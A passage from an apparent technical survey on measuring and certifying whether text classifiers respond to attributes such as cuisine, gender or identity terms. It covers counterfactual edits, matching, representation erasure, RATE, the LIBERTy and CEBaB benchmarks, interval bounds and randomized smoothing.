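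An attribute may affect the model's predictions even if editing it changes them no more than paraphrasing does. Some paraphrases slightly alter the meaning, which increases the baseline change that the targeted edit must exceed. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing".

Passing a stress test supports an even narrower conclusion, because the test covers only the texts tried. The commercial services in the CheckList study correctly rated every sentence like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. If the list of allowed swaps is short, a tester can draw a stronger conclusion by running the model on every text in the swap set.

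### Finding shortcuts that nobody listed

Stress tests also depend on someone thinking of the right edit. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates this step. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One such pattern is "the two sentences share more than two words".

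On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates left 395, checking and repairing the programs left 301, and merging rules that picked out largely the same examples left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then used 70% of a 5,000-example sample to test whether each pattern was associated with a label, and repeated the test on the other 30%. They kept the ten best patterns that passed both times.

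The next steps test whether a model uses these patterns. UNMASK first checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

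Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The predicted probability that the second sentence follows from the first fell by about 15 points when the overlap of more than two words was removed. The pairing of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" failed for both models, but that test had only 27 edited examples. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so the failure is weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern.

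On film reviews, UNMASK found many words associated with praise or complaint. Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and none passed. This is expected, because a good sentiment classifier should still recognize praise when an editor replaces "superb" with other words of praise.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites, from MNLI and a set of online comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label. The rewrites can still change other properties of the text, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one pattern. The procedure also compares the drop with zero, not with the drop after a paraphrase. This matters because the MNLI examples came from texts that really had the associated label, and a model is usually already confident about such texts, so almost any disruptive edit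 could lower its confidence.

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a short program can express, so it misses others, such as a writer's style. It also does not determine which patterns are irrelevant. The ten shortcuts it confirmed for predicting toxicity in the online comments included religious and racial terms, which a classifier should not treat as toxic in themselves. But the shortcut with the largest effect was the use of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often good evidence that a comment is toxic.

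## How can an attribute's effect on a classifier be estimated without true counterfactual texts?

An attribute's effect on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs on a text and on its counterfactual version. Estimators replace the missing version with an edited text, a similar text by someone else (matching), an altered internal state of the classifier, or the output of a second model trained to imitate the classifier. Each replacement introduces different errors, and the kind of estimator that did best on one benchmark did worse than simple matching on another.

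### Individual and average effects

Let f(x) be the probability of "positive" that a classifier gives a text x whose attribute has the value z. The *individual concept effect* of changing the attribute to z' is

f(X(z')) − f(x).

The *average concept effect* compares the whole population of writers under the two values:

E[f(X(z'))] − E[f(X(z))].

If the classifier has several labels, each effect is a list of differences, one per label. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced the individual version of the effect to judge methods meant to explain a model's predictions.

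Suppose we somehow knew the counterfactual versions of three favorable reviews of Mexican restaurants:

| Review | Output if Mexican | Output if Indian | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Praise with a joke | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Praise, but a complaint about the wait | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The average effect is zero even though the third review changes from positive to negative. Counterfactual invariance requires every individual effect to be zero, so a nonzero average rules it out, but a zero average does not show that it holds. The average absolute effect, about 0.17 here, is zero only if every individual effect is zero.

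The average effect also depends on which texts one starts from. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out that the effect of an attribute such as helpfulness can differ substantially between answers that already have it and answers that lack it.

### Why comparing groups of texts gives the wrong answer

The easiest estimate is the average output on texts with the attribute minus the average output on texts without it. For the 200 restaurant reviews, this gives cuisine an effect of 36 percentage points (68% minus 32%). The true effect is zero, because the classifier responds only to the writer's verdict. The difference comes entirely from the two websites.

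Reber and colleagues describe the same problem for sentiment. If the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos, the comparison counts the penalty for typos as an effect of sentiment. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Any estimator that depends only on the observed data can rank two attributes' effects in the wrong order for some model after a small change to the process behind the data, such as a hidden confounder.

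An estimator should hold confounders fixed, but not everything else. For example, an applicant's gender may affect their work experience, which affects what they write in a CV. Work experience is then a *mediator*, so the counterfactual CV may describe a different career. An estimator that keeps the career the same measures only gender's direct effect, not its total effect, though the direct effect may be what a developer wants to know.

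### Edited reviews and matched reviews

Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write the counterfactual texts. The workers rewrote each of 2,299 OpenTable reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different, which produced the CEBaB benchmark of 15,089 texts. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls from four stars to two. Five workers labeled every text, and the majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits.

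Unlike the cuisine, these four aspects should affect the predicted rating, and the pairs show whether they affect it by the right amount. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's by 1.90. The same change for service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42, so service affected BERT's rating too much.

Besides relying on the editor to make exactly the right changes, human editing is expensive, so Abraham and colleagues treat the edited pairs as a reference against which to test cheaper estimators. The simplest of these is *matching*:

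1. Predict the four aspects of every review with a separate classifier.
2. For a given review and a desired change, pick another original review that has the new value of the target aspect and the same values of the other three.
3. Subtract the tested model's output on the first review from its output on the second.

To estimate how the prediction would change if the rude waiter were friendly, one might compare the lobster review with "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", an example from Gat and colleagues. Both reviews praise the food and the ambiance and don't mention noise. Matching assumes that the remaining differences, such as length, style and the mention of pizza, don't affect the prediction or average out. With a single match they often do affect it, so Gat and colleagues average over several matches.

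The benchmark score is the distance between the estimated effect and the reference effect, averaged over pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which responds to both. Suppose the model has two labels and the reference effect is (+0.3, −0.3):

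| Estimated effect | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (−0.3, +0.3) | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |

The first estimate is too small but has the right sign, while the second has the right size and the wrong sign.

Abraham and colleagues compared matching with six published methods, and matching did best at capturing both the direction and the size of effects on BERT. Only two of the six equaled it on any of the distances. The comparison somewhat favored matching because it uses the predicted labels of all four aspects and the value to which the target aspect changes. Three of the methods it beat use neither. Without information on whether the food gets better or worse, for example, a method can hardly predict whether the rating will rise or fall.

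### Changing the representation instead of the text

A text model converts its input into a vector of numbers, called its internal representation, before it computes an output. Some estimators alter this vector instead of the text.

CausaLM trains a new version of the language model with two extra goals. The target attribute should be hard to predict from a text's vector, and a chosen confounder should remain easy to predict. A new classifier then learns the task from the new vectors, and the estimated effect is its output minus the original classifier's output. This assumes that training removed the attribute and changed nothing else that matters. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) report in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* that earlier research showed such adversarial training does not fully remove the information.

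*Linear erasure* keeps the original model. A method called INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vector h, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE, a later method, does the job in one calculation. It multiplies h by a matrix P chosen so that

Cov(Ph, Z) = 0,

where Cov is the covariance. When this holds, no linear predictor can guess Z from Ph better than a constant guess can. Nonlinear traces of the attribute may remain, and the rest of the network may use them.

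Erasure can also remove too much. In the restaurant data, cuisine is correlated with the verdict, so the part of the vector that encodes the verdict also covaries with cuisine. Removing that covariance alters the encoding of the verdict, which may change the output of a classifier that ignores cuisine. This is the same confounding problem that affects the group comparison.

Another limitation is that erasure estimates the effect of *removing* an attribute. A symptom can be absent from a patient's description, but it's not clear what a restaurant review with no cuisine would be. Lemberger and Saillenfest therefore insert a new value:

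1. Split the vector into a part h⊥, from which no linear predictor can recover the attribute, and a remainder h∥.
2. Among texts that have the new value z', fit a linear regression that predicts h∥ from h⊥.
3. For the text in question, keep h⊥ and replace h∥ with the regression's prediction, W(z')h⊥ + b(z').

One test used template sentences about people's moods, in which a program could swap the person's gender to produce the exact counterfactual. The effect was measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the mood probabilities, averaged over sentences. When women appeared in 80% of the joyful training texts and 20% of the others, the true effect of swapping gender was 0.225, and the estimate from the altered vectors was 0.280. When gender and mood were uncorrelated in training, the true effect was still 0.159, but the estimate was only 0.013, which would have led someone to conclude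 that the classifier almost ignored gender. The regression fills in what is typical of texts about the other gender, so it probably misses changes in the classifier's output that differ from sentence to sentence. Such changes can cancel out in an average effect but still violate invariance.

On CEBaB, the altered vectors gave a lower L2 error than matching (0.71 against 0.81) and a slightly higher cosine error (0.87 against 0.83). Neither difference was large compared with the variation between training runs.

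### Training a second model to predict the effect

A proxy model learns to imitate the classifier, including how its output changes when an attribute changes. S-Learner, a simple example from the CEBaB comparison, predicts the four aspects from the text, fits a logistic regression from those aspects to the classifier's output, and then changes one aspect in the regression to estimate that aspect's effect. This assumes that the four aspects explain the classifier's behavior well, although the classifier's input is the whole text.

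In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a copy of the classifier on two tasks. Given an ordinary review, the copy should reproduce the classifier's output. Given a review followed by a special token that means, for example, "change the food to negative", it should produce the classifier's output on an approximate counterfactual of that review. To estimate the effect for a new review, one runs the copy on the review with the token added and subtracts the classifier's output on the original review, so no second text is needed. Another version replaces the token with part of the hidden state from a different review that has the desired food rating. This forces the copy to store information about the food in a known part of its hidden state.

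The proxy still needs pairs of texts during training, and its accuracy depends heavily on their quality. For BERT, the lowest L2 error among earlier methods was 0.74. A proxy trained on 74,574 pairs of matched reviews reduced it to 0.63, and one trained on only 19,684 pairs of human edits reduced it to 0.45. The method assumes that the training pairs are good counterfactuals and that what the proxy learns from them carries over to new texts. Since the test pairs came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the human edits, some of the improvement may come from learning how those workers edit.

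### Edits written by a language model

Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the confounding aspects fixed. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, T5, on CEBaB's human edits, and built a better matching method. For the latter, they trained an encoder to place a review near its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from edits that had changed the wrong aspect. These are the errors on CEBaB, averaged over five classifiers and the three distances:

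| Estimator | One substitute text | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT edits, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, but the edits were clearly more accurate by this measure.

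This approach again assumes that the editor makes the right changes and no others. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) explicitly requires its edits to set the attribute reliably and alter only the corresponding features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language-model rewrites to train reward models and describes them as imperfect, on the grounds that exact textual counterfactuals are intractable.

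Generating a counterfactual text can cause large unintended changes. One technique infers the random noise behind each token choice in the language model that wrote the original text, alters the model, and generates the text again with the same noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers used this technique on short biographies, steering the model toward the other gender could also change the person's profession. Pona and colleagues propose carrying over a chosen high-level property, such as the profession, instead of the individual tokens, which requires someone to decide which properties to carry over.

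In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) check each edit by having a language model label the edited text for a list of concepts. The edit passes only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Otherwise, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to five times. The same model writes the edits and labels them, so it may overlook its own mistakes. Changes to anything not on the list, such as corrected spelling, would also go undetected.

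### Rewriting twice

Yang and colleagues use matched paraphrases to check whether an edit has a larger effect than rewording alone. Reber and colleagues try to remove the influence of the rewriter's habits from the estimate by comparing two rewritten texts with each other.

In their clearest test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that do start with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change the first letter and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. One review got these scores:

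| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos.

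The method, RATE, averages such differences over many texts. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The second is that the reward is a sum,

reward = A(attribute, untouched features) + B(features the rewriter may change).

For a text that has the attribute, the first rewrite scores A(without) + B₁ and the second scores A(with) + B₂. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the attribute's effect, A(with) − A(without), plus B₂ − B₁. By the first assumption, B₂ − B₁ is zero on average.

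The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter makes a text longer whenever it makes it more positive. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as sentiment, and the estimate includes both effects. The second fails if typos lower the score more in a positive review than in a negative one. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof only that the approach can work in some situations. B₂ − B₁ need not be zero for any particular text, so an average of zero from this method is weak evidence of invariance.

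In the experiment, the estimated effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from the group comparison and the single rewrite drifted further from zero. The researchers also measured how review length affects a sentiment classifier. When they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the group comparison's estimate changed greatly. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single rewrite's drifted slightly.

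For several reward models that developers use, the group comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, so some of what researchers call "length bias" may come from the evaluation data. One model was built partly to reduce another's length bias, but the improvement was smaller than the group comparison suggested.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

CEBaB's reference texts are themselves approximations, because crowdworkers had to imagine the other meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead generate texts from structural causal models that they wrote themselves. One of their three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. In that model, a nurse's department depends on gender and race:

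department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3.

Gender is coded 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for African American nurses. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. With an invented noise value of 0.8, an African American male nurse gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To find his counterfactual, we keep the noise the same and change gender to 0. This gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the female version works in intensive care. One of the benchmark's example pairs shows the same change.

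GPT-4o then writes each interview from the list of values, a template and a few invented facts about the person. The template and the facts stay the same for the counterfactual, and GPT-4o always outputs its most probable token, so there is no sampling noise. The other datasets contain patients' descriptions of their symptoms and job applicants' personal statements. The three datasets have 3,247 test pairs in total.

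Toker and colleagues estimated effects on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model for the tasks, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The *error distance* is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. *Order-faithfulness* is based on pairs of possible changes to the same text, such as removing a headache and removing dizziness. It measures how often the estimator and the reference agree, for each label, on which change raises that label's probability more, which would happen about half the time by chance.

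| Estimator | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
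| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The LEACE figures cover only the three fine-tuned models and the symptom data, where removing a concept makes sense. Gemini's edits did no better on that data, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

The winning method's lead depends on the model under study. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the tested classifiers. The method's error was 0.16 for the DeBERTa classifier but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on concept probabilities had an error of 0.52. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues had found that matching with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating worked no better than picking a random review with the new attribute value. Such an encoder probably places reviews with the same rating close together, so the matched review tends to have the same rating as the original, which hides the attribute's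 effect.

The choice of prompt does not explain why language-model edits did poorly. Toker and colleagues told Gemini to hold the confounders fixed and let the mediators vary, and they call this the best of four prompts. In their own averages, a prompt that held every other concept fixed had a slightly lower error (0.54 instead of 0.57), but this difference is small compared with the gap in error between these prompts and the best matching method.

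### Does synthetic text give a true reference?

Language-model edits beat matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues explain that on CEBaB, language models and crowdworkers both make small changes to existing texts. On LIBERTy, the reference texts follow equations that the editing model is not given, while the matched texts come from those same equations. Each benchmark therefore favors estimators whose substitute texts resemble its reference texts.

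Some of the error on LIBERTy is also unavoidable. Any noise value from 0.6 up to 1.6 puts the male nurse in psychiatry. His female counterpart works in intensive care if the noise is below 1.1 and in psychiatry otherwise. The interview gives the department but not the noise, so even an editor who knew the equation could not always tell which counterfactual was right. This is the identification problem that observational data cannot solve.

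Toker and colleagues call their reference "silver". It is exact for data from their process, because they know every equation and noise value. Real nurses' careers follow other rules, but this matters little because the aim is to measure how a classifier responds to texts. The weakness is that GPT-4o, which writes the texts, may change other things when the prompt says "female", and the benchmark counts all of those changes as effects of gender. In the example pair, the man is called James, while his female counterpart appears only as "Nurse", so a classifier that reacted to the missing name would seem to react to gender.

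Thirteen annotators rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in each pair in parallel worlds, with an average score of 4.44 out of 5. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications. These checks support the texts' plausibility but don't show that human writers would have made the same changes, so the ranking of estimators may not hold for human-written text.

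Toker and colleagues also use the pairs to measure the classifiers directly. They add up the absolute changes in a classifier's label probabilities, so opposite effects can't cancel. For gender in the nurse interviews, the score was 1.31 for Qwen, 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama. They suggest that developers trained the last two to respond less to demographic details. But those two weren't trained on the dataset's training examples, so they couldn't learn from them how gender relates to violence in the dataset. GPT-4o was also the most sensitive of the five models to race in these interviews, at 0.72. A low score for gender isn't necessarily better, because gender affects the risk of violence in the dataset's causal model, with a true effect of 1.27, and a classifier that was invariant to gender would therefore make worse predictions.

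## What can be proved about swapping identity terms?

For a short list of identity terms, a developer can prove whether swapping them changes a deterministic classifier's output on a given text. The swaps produce few enough texts that the developer can run the classifier on all of them. The developer can also replace every listed term with the same placeholder, which makes the versions identical. When many words may change at once, there are too many versions to list, so proofs rely on bounds, which can fail to confirm invariance even where it holds.

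"Some people are gay" received a toxicity score of 98%, while "Some people are straight" received 2%. Garg and colleagues attribute faults like this to the training data, where words such as "gay" are relatively common in comments that people labeled toxic.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues apply their edit-based definition of invariance to a list of identity terms and call the result *counterfactual token fairness*. For any two terms on the list, the edit function replaces every occurrence of each with the other.

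Some swaps should change the classifier's output. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Replacing "black" with "white" in a harmless comment about "black power" can make it toxic. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal outputs for such asymmetric counterfactuals can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may then miss an insult aimed at that group.

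They suggest focusing on comments that human raters labeled nontoxic. If a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to one group, most swaps would make it harmless, so the original and its edited versions deserve different scores. If the original is harmless, most of its edited versions will be harmless too. The "black power" example shows that this rule still lets some asymmetric pairs through. A proof takes the list of allowed swaps as given, so it cannot show that a pair does not belong on the list.

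### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three training methods on a small convolutional network, an older type of text classifier. They trained it on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms and holding out 12 others for testing.

- *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same IDENTITY token before the classifier receives the text.
- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped, and gives each copy the original's label.
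- *Counterfactual logit pairing* adds a penalty to the training loss: λ × |g(x) − g(x')|. Here g is the log-odds that a comment is toxic, x' is a randomly swapped version of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The table gives the average change in the predicted probability after a swap, for short comments from another forum:

| Method | Nontoxic comments, training terms | Nontoxic comments, held-out terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
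|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Only blindness guarantees a gap of zero for any comment in which single listed terms are swapped, and this guarantee follows from how the method works. The other methods reward the classifier during training for treating some sampled swaps alike, which does not limit how it treats the rest. On a separate set of artificial nontoxic sentences, augmentation increased the average gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

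The guarantee covers only the terms on the list, and "Christian" was one of the held-out terms. The blind classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a toxicity of 0.16 and "Some people are Muslim" 0.61, a difference of 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary classifier.

An invariant output can also be wrong. The blind classifier gave 0.61 to each of the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would remove all four. The IDENTITY token on its own scored 0.54, probably because it replaces every listed term and so takes on a mixture of their associations with toxic comments. The classifier trained using logit pairing with λ = 5 gave all four sentences 0.13 or 0.14, so the same website would correctly keep them.

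None of the methods noticeably changed how well the classifier ranked toxic comments above nontoxic ones overall. On comments that mention identity terms, however, the fairer classifiers missed more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues found 83 such comments that the ordinary classifier got right and the λ = 5 classifier got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The λ = 5 classifier was right and the ordinary one wrong in only 20 cases, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

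Applying the penalty only to nontoxic comments did not avoid this problem. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. The penalty pushes the classifier's internal vectors for the identity terms close together. Because the classifier uses the same vectors for every comment, it also can no longer distinguish the terms where the difference matters.

### When listing every swap is a proof

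If the list has 50 terms and a comment mentions one of them, the swap set contains 50 texts, including the original. If a deterministic classifier gives all 50 the same label, this proves that it is invariant for this comment and this list. The proof holds for a classifier of any size, even if the tester can't see its weights. If two labels differ, the tester has found a specific violation.

The number of texts grows quickly if several mentions can change independently. Three mentions give 50³ = 125,000 texts, which a classifier would process in about two minutes at 1,000 texts per second. Ten mentions give about 10¹⁷ texts, which would take roughly three million years at the same rate.

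Counterfactual token fairness requires far fewer runs, because each edit exchanges two terms throughout the text. A comment that contains k different terms from a list of 50 has

k(50 − k) + k(k − 1)/2

edited versions. The first part counts swaps with terms that are not in the comment, and the second counts swaps between terms that are. One, two and three different terms give 49, 97 and 144 edited versions, however often each term occurs. A tester can therefore settle the question exactly for any particular comment of ordinary length. The definition covers every possible comment, though, and nobody can list those. Blindness does cover them all, because its proof depends on how the classifier processes text and not on a set of test comments.

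Listing every version of a text becomes impossible once ordinary words may change too. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let each word of a film review change to any of up to eight similar words. The median review then had 10³¹ versions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses exhaustive search as the exact check and interval bounds as a fast substitute, because the running time of the bounds does not grow with the number of combinations.

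### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range that is sure to contain the classifier's output for every allowed version of a text. Jia and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each position in the text, collect the vectors of all words allowed there. Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Compute the range of every number in the next layer from the ranges in the previous one. For a weighted sum, the minimum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For a product of two numbers, the extremes are among the four products of the endpoints.
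3. Repeat this for every layer. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, the classifier gives the correct label to every version.

This method is *sound*, meaning that a certificate is never wrong, but it is *incomplete*, meaning that it can miss true cases of invariance. For an invented example, take an insulting comment that mentions one of three groups. Each term has a vector of two numbers, and the classifier labels the comment toxic if 0.6 + 2 × first − second is positive:

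| Term | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gay | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| straight | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Muslim | (0.4, −0.2) | 1.6 |

All three versions get the label "toxic". In the box, the first number ranges from −0.1 to 0.4 and the second from −0.2 to 0.5. The lowest score in the box is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the label. That score combines the first number for "straight" with the second number for "gay", and no term has this vector. Running the classifier once on each version would have shown that the label stays the same.

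Interval arithmetic also ignores the fact that some quantities change together. Suppose a classifier gives each term a weight that depends only on the term, and a score is the weight at one position minus the weight at another. If a comment mentions the same term in both positions and every swap changes both mentions, the score is always 0. But if the weight ranges from −0.3 to 0.4, interval arithmetic lets the two weights vary independently, so it gives the score a minimum of −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 and a maximum of 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The bounds for the next layer must then cover scores that never occur.

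Jia and colleagues counter this imprecision by training the network to minimize a weighted combination of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss computed from the intervals, which favors networks with tight bounds. They also train the layer that produces the word vectors, so that a box fits closely around each group of similar words. When an adversary chose the substitutions, the resulting classifiers got 75% of film reviews right, compared with 35% after data augmentation and 8% after ordinary training.

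Deep networks are harder to certify because each layer makes the ranges it receives less precise. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a useful interval certificate for BERT.

### Smoothing the classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by certifying a different classifier, built from many runs of the original one. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proposes a version in which every word has a set of possible replacements. The smoothed classifier creates many versions of the text by randomly drawing a replacement for each word, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the most common label.

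The certificate depends on how much the replacement sets overlap. If someone swaps one word for another, and the two words share 90% of their replacements, then 90% of the random draws could have come from either text. The original classifier might label the remaining 10% in any way, so a label's share of the votes can change by at most 10 percentage points. If several words change, the maximum shift is

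1 − (overlap₁ × overlap₂ × …).

Suppose a comment gets 75% of the votes for "nontoxic" and 25% for "toxic", and every overlap is 90%. After one swap, "nontoxic" still has at least 65%, so the label is certain to stay the same. With three swaps, the maximum shift is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 percentage points. The share for "nontoxic" could then fall to 47.9%, so the label is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

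Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a random sample of versions, so each certificate has a small probability, set by the user in advance, of being wrong. The method needs only the original classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT. On film reviews, the smoothed BERT was certifiably correct under all allowed substitutions for 87.35% of the test set. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of unmodified reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after a word-substitution attack.

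Larger replacement sets make the classifier smoother but obscure the text's meaning. With up to 100 replacements per word, a convolutional network got 88.1% of unmodified reviews right and 81.2% certifiably right. With up to 1,000, those figures fell to 67.5% and 65.1%. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original gets no guarantee. For language models, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes smoothing as impractical because running the smoothed model takes orders of magnitude more computation.

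Identity terms allow a simpler version, in which every term on the list has the whole list as its replacement set. All overlaps are 100%, so the formula gives a maximum shift of zero. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" produce the same random versions, so the smoothed classifier must give them the same output. If a comment contains one identity term and the list has 50, a developer can run all 50 versions and average the outputs, with no sampling error. This gives the same kind of guarantee as blindness and requires no retraining, but it has the same weakness. With only "gay" and "straight" on the list, the toxicity scores of 98% and 2% average to 50% for both sentences, although neither is toxic.

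### Does protection against synonyms help with identity terms?

A classifier that ignores small changes in wording might also react less to identity terms. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested this on detecting toxic comments and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They used interval bounds to train a convolutional network and SAFER to train BERT. The usual synonym lists allow "girl" to be replaced by "women" but not by "boy", so certificates based on them do not cover gender swaps. In another version, the researchers added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the lists.

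They measured fairness between groups, not the effect of swaps. For each group, they took the difference between the group's true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the classifier finds) and the overall rate, and added up the absolute differences. For toxicity, they also added the same sum for false positives. Lower is better:

| Task and classifier | Ordinary training | Synonym robustness | With gender swaps added |
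|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, convolutional network | 0.508 | 0.184 | 0.237 |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.553 | 0.286 | 0.347 |
| Occupation, convolutional network | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.104 |
| Occupation, BERT | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.097 |

Robustness to synonym swaps reduced the gaps in all four cases, though only slightly for occupations. Adding gender swaps helped with occupations, where the groups were men and women, but gave worse results on toxicity than synonyms alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the toxicity groups also included gay, bisexual, transgender and non-binary people, whom the added swaps did not cover.

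The improvement usually came with worse task performance, except for BERT on toxicity. A small gap between groups can also result from poor detection, since a classifier that never finds a toxic comment has a true positive rate of zero for every group. Equal error rates do not establish invariance either, and Garg and colleagues point out that the swapped texts may never appear in the data if the terms occur in different contexts. The study is therefore evidence that training for synonym robustness can reduce group disparities, but the synonym certificates prove nothing about identity terms that the lists leave out.

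### Certificates for a salary classifier

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) tried to certify gender swaps directly in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They turned 1994 US census records into sentences such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced" and trained the transformers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

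Their certificates use *zonotopes*, which can track quantities that change together. A zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number β between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the weight between −0.3 and 0.4 becomes 0.05 + 0.35β. If both positions have the same β, subtracting one weight from the other gives exactly 0. Nonlinear steps in the network still require approximations, so this method is also incomplete.

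The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the word vectors so that gendered words are very close together, then freeze them.
2. Train the transformer on the salary task.
3. For each sentence, find the largest distance by which every coordinate of every word vector could change at once while the method can still prove that the prediction stays the same.
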